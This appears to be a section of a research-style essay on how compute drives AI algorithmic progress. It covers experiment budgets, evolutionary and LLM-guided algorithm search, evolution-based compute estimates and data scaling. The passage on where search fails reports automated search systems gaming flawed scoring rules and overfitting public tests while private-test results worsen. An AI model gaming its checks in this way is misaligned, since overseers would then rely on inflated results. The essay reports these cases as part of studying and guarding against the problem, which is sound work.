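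Lourie and colleagues tested how much researchers can learn from small trials by revisiting where to put *normalization* steps in a Transformer. These steps keep a network's numbers in a stable range and can go after each main block of calculations (post-norm) or before it (pre-norm). Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. Lourie's team trained about 1,500 models with up to 134 million parameters, which used roughly as much computing as training five models with a billion parameters. Pre-norm was easier to tune and improved faster over the sizes tested.

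Beyond those sizes, the answer depended on how they fitted the curves. Post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm eventually if the fit allowed each design its own lowest possible loss, but pre-norm stayed ahead if the fit assumed the same lowest loss for both. They chose pre-norm based on all the evidence, including how hard each design was to tune. They also already knew which design had won, which a team facing a new question would not know.

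Small trials are least reliable for testing changes in data. When two models learn from the same data, the one with the lower loss normally has better abilities, so researchers can compare designs by loss alone. They can't do this when the data differs. Many small trials can also use a lot of computing in total. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) used small models to predict which blend of data would work best for larger ones, and the small runs together took about as much computing as the large ones. The method would save more computing if the final run were longer.

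In Forethought's interviews, *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, researchers said that some methods help only at large scale and that compute for large experiments could be a bottleneck. Small experiments, they said, are limited mostly by the time it takes to write the code, so cheaper chips would do little to increase their number.

### What companies spend on experiments

AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) added data from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public.

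| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder is an upper limit on what the companies spent on experiments, because it also covers synthetic data generation, basic research, and the training of models they never released. Nobody outside these companies knows how much went to each.

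The OpenAI figure depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that it trained for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, most of the roughly $500 million that Epoch AI attributes to all of OpenAI's final runs. Total R&D compute spending is also uncertain. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, where the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research spending $2 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, total R&D compute would be $7 billion, and final runs would make up about 7% of it.

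For MiniMax, the largest uncertainty is the cost of its video model Hailuo. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of the total cost falls to about 12%, though Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they could not remove the cost of Hailuo research from that total.

All these figures measure spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips sit idle between runs and while researchers look for bugs. If final runs got twice as many operations from each dollar, then final runs that took 10% of the spending would use 18% of the operations, and more than four fifths would still go to other work.

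Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can find out which ideas have already worked. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to tell whether Denain and Wu are right. If they are, the results of expensive experiments also help companies that didn't pay for them.

### How much compute published innovations used

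In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used in the experiments that the original paper described. The Transformer experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Those for DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, took 1.7 × 10^23, over 4,000 times as much.

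The compute used for innovations that needed a substantial number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year by the estimate Barnett cites, so researchers were also spending more. Compute for final training runs grew faster than compute for these innovations. If the compute needed per innovation keeps growing 2.53-fold a year while a laboratory's experimental compute triples, the laboratory will have enough for about 19% more innovations each year.

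Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Most of these do the same calculation faster, so researchers need only a few training steps to check the speed, but they may still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's stored numbers over many chips, required machines that could do 50,000 trillion operations a second, equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100 chips. He concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, the two caps exclude different innovations, and by his catalogue's figures only about 14 of the 36 were within both.

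Older discoveries also make up much of the half that fits under the compute cap. All eight innovations dated 2024 used at least 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, more than the roughly 2 × 10^21 that went into GPT-2. If Barnett's trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, so a cap that once allowed half of all discoveries could later block most of them. Compute use may have grown partly because researchers who have more compute tend to use it even when a smaller experiment would do. Barnett expects that if compute were scarce, they would run smaller trials, stop weak ones sooner and look for different kinds of innovation.

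The strongest objection to the catalogue is that it includes only successes. Papers seldom report the compute used on failed ideas. If every success took nine failures of the same size, the true compute requirements would be ten times higher. That would reduce the number of innovations that fit under the GPT-2 cap only from about 20 to 15, because the innovations differ so widely in how much compute they needed.

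More seriously, Barnett also leaves out most of the compute that later teams used to confirm an innovation at large scale. A trial on Reflection AI's 6-billion-parameter rung takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a hundred times the GPT-2 cap. Researchers under such a cap could still have discovered many of the methods, but they could not have checked them the way a company does before it risks a large training run. The catalogue also excludes post-training and the unpublished methods of closed laboratories, which may require more or less compute.

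### The limit set by time

More computing cannot shorten a sequence of trials in which each trial depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a team plans 64 trials that take a week each. With enough chips, it can run all 64 at once and finish in a week. If it runs eight at a time and uses the results to choose the next eight, the work takes eight weeks. Ten times as many chips would let it run 80 trials in each round, but eight rounds would still take eight weeks.

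Testing more ideas in each round brings diminishing returns. If the gains from untested ideas follow a bell curve, the best of 10 ideas will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 will be 2.5 above it. If the average idea gains nothing, running ten times as many trials therefore improves the best result by about two thirds. The team also needs 100 ideas worth testing, and finding them may be harder than running the trials unless software can generate them.

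A laboratory can shorten each trial by dividing it among more chips, but communication between the chips limits how much time this saves. Smaller models are quicker and cheaper to train, and one with 4 million parameters takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, so a researcher can learn from several in a day. Beam's full-scale pretraining run took just under four weeks on 6,144 chips, so a company could complete about 13 such runs in a row in a year. If each run took as long as Epoch AI estimates GPT-4.5's did, the company could complete between two and four.

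Bundling many changes into one large test run reduces the number of slow steps. But if the bundle does worse than predicted, the team has to run more trials to find out which change caused the problem.

OpenAI may have run into this limit with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that new post-training methods for reasoning models could match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments than OpenAI had time or compute to run while competitors were releasing better coding models, so it used them on a smaller model. This explanation comes from outside OpenAI, but it fits the company's known spending. OpenAI's R&D compute budget was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was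 probably smaller than its predecessor's.

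## Evolutionary and automated search for algorithms

In evolutionary search, a program chooses what to test, whereas people made that choice in the trials described so far. Evolutionary search is the most direct way to turn compute into new algorithms, because a longer search takes more experimental compute (E) but hardly any more research labour (L).

### How the search works

In 2018 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used evolutionary search to design networks for image recognition. Their program worked like this:

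1. It generated a *population* of 100 random network designs, trained each one briefly and recorded its accuracy.
2. It drew 25 designs at random and picked the most accurate of them as a parent.
3. It copied the parent with one random change (a *mutation*), such as replacing one operation with another.
4. It trained the new design, recorded its accuracy and added it to the population.
5. It removed the oldest design and returned to step 2.

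Most mutations make a design worse, but accurate designs become parents more often, so helpful changes accumulate. Removing the oldest design instead of the worst one limits the effect of luck. A design that scored well by chance soon disappears, and its lineage survives only if its descendants also score well when the program trains them.

The cost of a search is:

compute = number of candidates × compute per candidate

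Real's team tested 20,000 designs on 450 graphics processors in about a week, which comes to about 75,600 processor-hours, or 3.8 hours per design. Each test took so little computing because the networks were small and trained for only 25 passes through the data. The researchers later trained an enlarged version of the best design for 600 passes. Training every small network for that long would have occupied the same processors for nearly six months.

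### Searching for network designs

Real's work was part of a wave of *neural architecture search* that Barret Zoph and Quoc Le started with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They trained a recurrent network to generate designs instead of mutating existing ones. It output each design as a string of settings and was rewarded based on the finished network's accuracy, so it gradually produced more strings like the successful ones.

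The search covered 12,800 designs and used 800 graphics processors. It took three to four weeks according to one survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), and two weeks according to another, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). It produced an image network better than most human designs and a recurrent unit for text that beat the LSTM.

Much of the credit may belong to the people who chose what to search. To save compute, later researchers searched only for a small building block, which they stacked many times to make a network, so every candidate had a sensible overall structure. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) compared a learned search of this kind with a random search that used the same amount of compute. The learned search found a network that was only a little over one percentage point more accurate.

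Li and Talwalkar (2019) found in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* that random search that stopped weak candidates early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on both of the field's standard tests. A second version of random search, in which all candidates shared one set of trained parameters, achieved the best result so far for an architecture search on the text test.

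Many developers used EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two families of image networks that came partly from automated search. Developers of language models mostly kept using the Transformer, which people had designed.

### Searching for learning rules

Architecture search changes a network's structure but not its learning rule. *AutoML-Zero* (2020), from Google, searched for the whole learning algorithm. Each candidate was a short program made of basic mathematical operations, and the population began with empty programs. The tasks were so small that a single processor core could test thousands of programs a second.

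The evolutionary search produced neural networks trained by gradient descent, which uses backpropagation to reduce error step by step. When the researchers started from an existing algorithm instead, the search adapted it to the task. It added something like dropout when a network was likely to memorise its data, and a falling learning rate when the network had to learn fast. Researchers already knew all of these methods, so practitioners had little to adopt.

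In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google gave their searches a much better starting point, AdamW, the most common *optimizer*. An optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to a network's parameters. The searches took about 3,000 chip-days on Google's own TPU chips and led to a simpler optimizer called Lion. At each step, Lion changes every parameter by the same basic amount and uses the data only to choose the direction. It stores one running average per parameter, while AdamW stores two.

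Lion cut the compute needed to train some image models by up to a factor of five, and Google used it in a system that predicts ad clicks. Its advantage on language models was smaller. Most developers of large language models stayed with AdamW or moved to Muon, an optimizer that people designed.

In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind published a learning rule for *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The rule was a neural network that determined what many game-playing programs learned from their experience. The researchers adjusted the network to make the programs play better, using gradient descent to calculate the changes instead of making random mutations. The search ran for 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores. The new rule beat every existing one on 57 Atari games and also did well on games not used in the search. DeepMind released it to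 other researchers, but the published tests covered games, not language models.

### Language models as the source of variation

A random change to a working program usually breaks it, but a language model trained on a lot of code can propose changes that run and have some chance of helping. DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, used a language model in this way to evolve single Python functions. Its best-known result was a *cap set*, a set of points with no three on a line, that had 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) notes that only 4 of 140 runs found the larger set. At that rate, about 80 runs are needed for a 90% chance of finding it at least once.

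AlphaEvolve is DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results.
2. AlphaEvolve draws an earlier program from its database, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model replies with edits. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies most of the ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
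4. AlphaEvolve runs the edited program through increasingly hard tests and drops it if it fails an early one.
5. The program goes into the database with its scores, and the cycle repeats.

FunSearch used millions of samples from its language model, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. A simple model explains how a better proposer can make such a difference. If a share q of the proposed changes are improvements, and the final program needs m improvements one after another, then:

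candidates needed ≈ m / q

One of AlphaEvolve's best programs took 15 successive mutations. Finding 15 improvements would take 1.5 million candidates if one proposal in 100,000 helps, but only 3,000 if one in 200 does. These shares are invented, but they give totals of about the right size.

A search that tests fewer candidates can spend longer on each one. Each FunSearch test could take at most 20 minutes on one processor, so 1.5 million of them would take up to 500,000 hours. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate, so 3,000 tests of that length would take 300,000 hours. A test of that length can train a small model, which would have been far too slow for FunSearch.

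The better proposals require more inference compute (K), but the extra compute seems worthwhile. When Novikov and colleagues replaced AlphaEvolve's models with a single small one, it made less progress for the same budget. FunSearch, by contrast, had gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve also did worse without evolution, when every prompt contained the original program.

### What AlphaEvolve found

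AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and for 56 years nobody had found a better one that also works recursively on larger matrices. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it on about 20%.

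Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. The table combines results from Novikov and colleagues with those from a later progress report, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to data-centre machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| Matrix multiplication code for training Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
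| Attention code for a Transformer in wide use | 32% faster |
| Rules for what to keep in fast memory | Two days of search did what had taken people months |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less excess writing to storage |

Google put the scheduling rule and the Gemini code into regular use, and it now routinely uses AlphaEvolve to design its TPU chips. One early chip improvement removed unnecessary bits, but other design software found the same bits independently. Klarna, a payments company and outside customer, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. These results come from Google and its customers, and they don't show what engineers with the same computing budget would have achieved.

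The 1% saving in Gemini's training time is worth a lot of money but is small next to ordinary algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it falls by 1% about every three days. The saving was small because the improved code accounted for only about 5% of training time. Another 1% saving every week would make training about 1.7 times faster after a year, but only if Google kept finding parts of the system with as much left to save.

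### Successors in 2026

Newer systems need even fewer candidates. In 2025 ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system by Robert Lange and colleagues, improved on the best published answer to a circle-packing problem after trying only about 150. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script that broke ten circle-packing records at a cost of $28. The script keeps only its best program and prompts a language model for one change at a time, whereas evolutionary search normally maintains a population of programs.

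*AgentDiscover* (2026) also leaves most of the search to the language model, which works as an agent with little surrounding software. It matched or beat four more elaborate systems on all 11 problems in its main comparison, which ranged from scheduling to geometry. On some of the mathematical problems, it also slightly beat AlphaEvolve's published results. In one circle-packing problem, for example, it raised the total of the radii from 2.6358 to 2.6360. Gains this small suggest that there is little room left for improvement on that problem, so it can no longer be used to tell which system is better.

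Google DeepMind has moved to teams of agents that prove their results correct. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes how such teams improved quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. According to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026), the gains reached a factor of 290, and the proof checker Lean verified the mathematics. Gains of that size are far larger than those in Google's data centres, but the algorithms cannot be put to practical use until there are quantum computers that can run them.

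Other researchers use search to improve the system that does the searching. *LabBook* (2026) describes two examples. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves the code of AI coding agents and keeps an archive of variants, while Dream-RSI practises choosing what to try next by replaying finished searches, which takes little compute.

### What the search spends its effort on

A program can reach a better final score without containing a new idea. To check for new ideas, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four systems on 16 problems, with 100 rounds in each run (*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, 2026). The systems most often adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's structure or efficiency were much rarer but more likely to raise the score.

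The runs also wasted a lot of work. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. On the mathematical problems, the typical winning program was only six steps from the original, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that did not lead to the winning program.

Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of the runs and tuned their settings with an ordinary statistical method, using 24 tests for each program. In 13 of the 15 cases where they could make the comparison, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program at the end of the run. In one geometry problem, the full run reached a score of 0.521, while a tuned program from the middle of the run scored 0.886. On problems like these, the language model contributes mostly in the early rounds, and methods that need less computing could do much of the later work.

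### Where the search fails

Because a search needs hundreds or thousands of tests, it works best where each test takes little compute. For language models, the compute needed rises quickly with the scale of the test. On Reflection AI's scaling ladder, a thousand trials on the smallest rung would take about a sixth as much compute as Beam's pretraining, and a thousand on the largest rung nearly 70 times as much. Time is also a limit, since 15 successive improvements would take at least two months if each test took 100 hours.

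The usual remedy is a substitute test that takes less compute, called a *proxy*. But small models are misleading proxies for ideas whose advantage appears only at scale. Chen's team therefore retested the most promising optimizers on much larger tasks before choosing Lion. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that evolves the proxies along with the programs and regularly checks the proxies against the real test. In five fields, the system needed 59% fewer real tests than a search without proxies to reach the same improvement. Searches that use proxies still need some full-scale tests.

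Searches also exploit mistakes in the scoring rule, because they keep whatever scores highest. On a signal-processing problem in the *AgentDiscover* comparison, the new system scored 0.926 and its nearest rival 0.823. In a corrected version of the problem, they scored 0.795 and 0.779, a much smaller lead.

Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar problem in programming contests, where a search uses the results of public tests but private tests determine the final ranking. Two of the four systems did worse on the private tests for at least 30% of their problems, even though their public scores had risen. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests.

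Google guarded against this by testing its new matrix code on inputs the search had never used, and by measuring the scheduling rule's effect after deployment. A proof is a stronger safeguard for mathematical results. A single run's results can also be due to luck. *TurboEvolve* (2026) points out that results vary so much between runs that confirming an improvement is expensive.

Finally, a search can look more inventive than it is because people have already put their insight into it. In architecture search, they put it into the set of possible designs, which is why random search did so well. Language models add knowledge from the code and papers they were trained on, and users add their own when they decide what to score. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes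 experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Some of the time saved on inventing algorithms can therefore go into describing the problem.

### Repeating biological evolution

A search that used no human insight would have to produce intelligence from very simple beginnings, as natural selection did. Moravec and Chalmers both argued from evolution that human-level AI is feasible. In one version of the argument, fast enough computers could repeat evolution in simulation.

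Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated what this would take. They counted 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, which makes 10^24 neurons, and multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals. They then assumed that a computer would simulate a billion years of these nervous systems in one year. The speed it needs depends on how much detail the simulation includes:

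| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron in real time | FLOP/s for the whole simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1–10 | 10^34–10^35 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9–10^10 | 10^43–10^44 |

The paper gives a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, but its inputs give a low end of about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10^16 FLOP/s. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years, so a century at that rate would make them only about 10^15 times faster.

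In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate for her forecasts of AI, which compared the compute needed for AI with several biological quantities. Her *evolution anchor* is the total computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her assumptions. The average ancestor had about as much computing power as a nematode worm, and about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed about 10^25 FLOP/s, and over roughly 10^16 seconds:

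10^25 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

The lowest figure in the table is about 3 × 10^41 FLOP over the year, so the two estimates nearly agree if the simplest simulation is good enough. Training GPT-4.5 took about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, using the top of Epoch AI's ranges and 40% of the chips' peak speed. The evolution anchor is more than 10^14 times as much.

Engineers could evolve intelligence more efficiently than nature did. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, with a series of gradually harder tests, and judge each candidate in far less than a lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to choose between these figures.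 Their argument could require a reduction of as many as 30 orders of magnitude.

Sempere objected that Cotra had counted only the computation for the animals' nervous systems, although a simulation also needs an environment for them to live in, which raises the estimate. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists critics' estimates for simulating the whole Earth, which run from 10^45 FLOP to 10^60 if the simulation follows individual molecules. The higher figures apply only if intelligence needs a realistic world to evolve in, which Shulman and Bostrom considered unlikely.

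### What our own existence can tell us

All these estimates assume that one simulated Earth would be enough. But intelligence may evolve on only one planet in a million. A simulation would then need about a million planets, and Cotra's figure would rise from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP.

The evolution of humans doesn't establish that intelligence evolves easily, because of an *observer selection effect*. However rarely intelligence evolves, everyone who asks how often it does lives on a planet where it did. To show how much depends on the treatment of this effect, Shulman and Bostrom compared the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the hypothesis that it evolves on one in 10^1000 of them.

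Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. All members of that group would find that they had evolved, whether intelligence evolves easily or not, so human existence favours neither hypothesis. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that people should favour hypotheses under which more observers exist. This makes easy evolution about 10^1000 times as likely as it seemed before, which no realistic evidence could outweigh. Some philosophers distrust the second assumption because it leads to such a confident answer from almost no evidence.

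Those who accept only the first assumption can still use evidence from animals outside our own ancestry, because the selection effect only guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors. Octopuses, crows and elephants all developed complex learning and tool use separately from humans. The last ancestor that humans shared with octopuses was a small worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Getting from a primitive nervous system to a clever animal is therefore probably not very hard, unless these animals' brains work in a way that could never lead to human-level intelligence.

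The timing of human evolution also helps. Suppose intelligence requires n steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time t is then proportional to t^n. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years, and Earth may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among planets where intelligence evolves in time, the share where it appears as early as it did here is:

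(4.5 / 5.6)^n

The probability is about a fifth with 7 steps but less than one in a billion with 100, so evolution probably did not need a long series of lucky accidents. By the same reasoning, at most one such step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. The largest remaining gap in the argument is the origin of nervous systems. These seem to have evolved only once on Earth, and all the intelligent animals inherited theirs from the same ancestor, so their intelligence doesn't show how likely that first step was.

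## Producing and processing larger datasets

Machine learning can draw on the vast human knowledge stored in text, pictures and recordings, while simulated evolution would have to start without any. Cheap computing makes it easier both to create, collect and store this data and to train programs on it. People can end up with far more data than they have the computing power to process, or with far more computing power than their data requires.

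### Simple methods with more data

By 2001 there were hundreds of billions of words of text online, but researchers in language processing still mostly tested their methods on collections of a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, used a billion words. They worked at Microsoft and wanted a better grammar checker. Before spending money on better algorithms, they tested how well existing ones worked with much more text.

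Banko and Brill trained four learning methods to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". One of the methods looked only at the word before and the word after. Nobody had to label the right answers, because well-edited text already contains them. The training text came from news, science, government and literature, and the test set was a million words from the Wall Street Journal. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in training text, up to a billion words. Letting several methods vote, a popular refinement at the time, added little beyond a million words of training text and lowered accuracy on the largest training sets.

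*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) explained why simple methods with more data tend to beat elaborate ones with less. Many expressions in language are individually rare but collectively common. A short list of general rules misses most of them, but a program that counts phrases in a trillion words will have counted many. The translation programs of the time consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases, and used general rules only where these worked better, as with dates. Some tasks also require a threshold amount of data. A program that repaired photographs with pieces of other photographs did badly with thousands to choose from, and quite well with millions.

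The alternative was to write the knowledge down by hand. One project did this for a chemistry textbook, at $10,000 a page.

Halevy and his co-authors also saw that some tasks lack free data. Speech recognition and translation had advanced quickly because people transcribe and translate every day for their own reasons, leaving millions of examples. Nobody routinely labels the grammar of sentences, so researchers had to pay experts to do it. More computing does not by itself supply the missing data. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* pointed out in 2017 that graphics processors and vision networks had improved greatly since 2012, while the largest image dataset had stayed the same size.

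### How much data a training run needs

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute has to choose between a larger model and more data, since compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best balance. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. The usual form of this *Chinchilla rule* is 20 tokens per parameter, so for a model with N parameters:

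training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

Training with 10^24 FLOP calls for a model with about 91 billion parameters and about 1.8 trillion tokens of data. With a hundred times as much compute, or 10^26 FLOP, the model and the dataset each need to be only ten times as large, which brings the dataset to 18 trillion tokens.

The rule follows from a formula in which a model makes some errors because it is too small and others because it has seen too little text. With D as the number of tokens, and with rounded constants that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives for the 20-to-1 ratio, it is:

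loss = minimum + a / N^0.35 + 2.85a / D^0.35

At 20 tokens per parameter, the last two terms are equal. If each is set to 1, a model four times as large, trained on a quarter of the text, takes the same compute, but its terms are 0.62 and 1.62, which add up to 2.24 instead of 2. DeepMind's Gopher was close to this case, with 280 billion parameters and one or two tokens for each. Hoffmann's team used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

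Model size and data should grow at the same rate only if their exponents are about equal. Gundlach and colleagues used 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. With those values, the best use of 100 times as much compute is to train a model 8 times as large on 12.5 times as much data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which better data also lowered the best number of tokens per parameter.

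Developers have since gone far above 20 tokens per parameter, because the rule accounts only for training compute. By the formula above, a model half the size reaches the same loss with 2.5 times as many tokens, which takes 25% more training compute. In the 10^24 example, that means 46 billion parameters and 4.6 trillion tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model saves 91 billion operations per token. After about 2.7 trillion tokens of use, the savings equal the extra training compute.

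The ratios below come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* and, for Qwen3, from *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a list of open models.

| Model | Year | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 214 | 214 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 | 484 |
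| Qwen3 0.6B | 2025 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixtures of experts, which do best with more tokens per active parameter than ordinary models do, so only part of their high ratio departs from the rule. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives another reason to train small models on a lot of text. If users will run a model many times on each problem, a smaller model saves compute on every run.

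### Turning compute into data

Developers also use computing to improve the data itself, most simply by filtering web pages. OpenWebText, a 2019 open copy of GPT-2's training data, included only pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, about 9 billion tokens. Developers now use a small model to score every page of a much larger crawl. They then train trial models on the filtered text and keep the filter whose models do best, so better filters depend partly on experimental compute (E). Quality filtering made each token in the open dataset FineWeb-Edu about eight times as useful, according to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

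Language models can also write training text (*synthetic data*), often by rephrasing existing pages. Nvidia documented this for Nemotron 3 Nano, a 2025 model, and released the data. It took fairly good pages from 110 crawls of the web and had another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rewrite them with five different prompts. This produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Nvidia's description does not include the compute, but the number of active parameters in each model gives a rough estimate:

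writing the text ≈ 2 × (3 × 10^9) × (2.1 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

training the model ≈ 6 × (3.5 × 10^9) × (25 × 10^12) ≈ 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Writing the text took about 2.4% as much compute as training the model on its 25 trillion tokens. This is an underestimate, because it leaves out reading the original pages, filtering them and testing the results. But other developers can train on the same text for years, which spreads the compute used to write it over more training runs.

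Some developers rely on synthetic text much more than others. Meta used no text from other language models to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Later that year, about 40% of the training data for Microsoft's Phi-4 was synthetic and another 15% was rewritten web text. The American company Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, of which about 8 trillion were synthetic. In 2025, the French company Pleias expanded 50,000 Wikipedia articles into 200 billion tokens, about 4 million per article, and trained small models on nothing else.

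The reported gains are large. In 2025, DatologyAI's BeyondWeb project trained models 7.7 times faster by systematically rephrasing web pages, though the company sells such data. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 matched Qwen3 32B with about a sixth of the training tokens, which shows how much careful data work in general can reduce the training needed.

Some of these savings move compute elsewhere instead of removing it. In *distillation*, a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute, but the teacher had to be trained first. Synthetic text similarly carries over some of what the model that generated it learned in training. If researchers count only the final training run, algorithmic efficiency (A) rises faster than if they count all the compute behind the data.

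For problems with automatic checkers, a model can generate its own training data. In reinforcement learning on such problems, the model tries each one many times, the checker grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The compute needed per correct solution depends heavily on how good the model already is, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing, however much compute it uses. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts uses a million tokens per correct solution on average, while one that succeeds half the time uses 20,000.

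Falling prices also make larger datasets easier to produce. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the cost of running one set of AI tests has been falling about 73-fold a year. It concludes that the reasoning texts used in later stages of training are becoming very cheap to produce. Inference compute (K) is therefore increasingly a source of training data as well as answers.

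### Data's share of algorithmic progress

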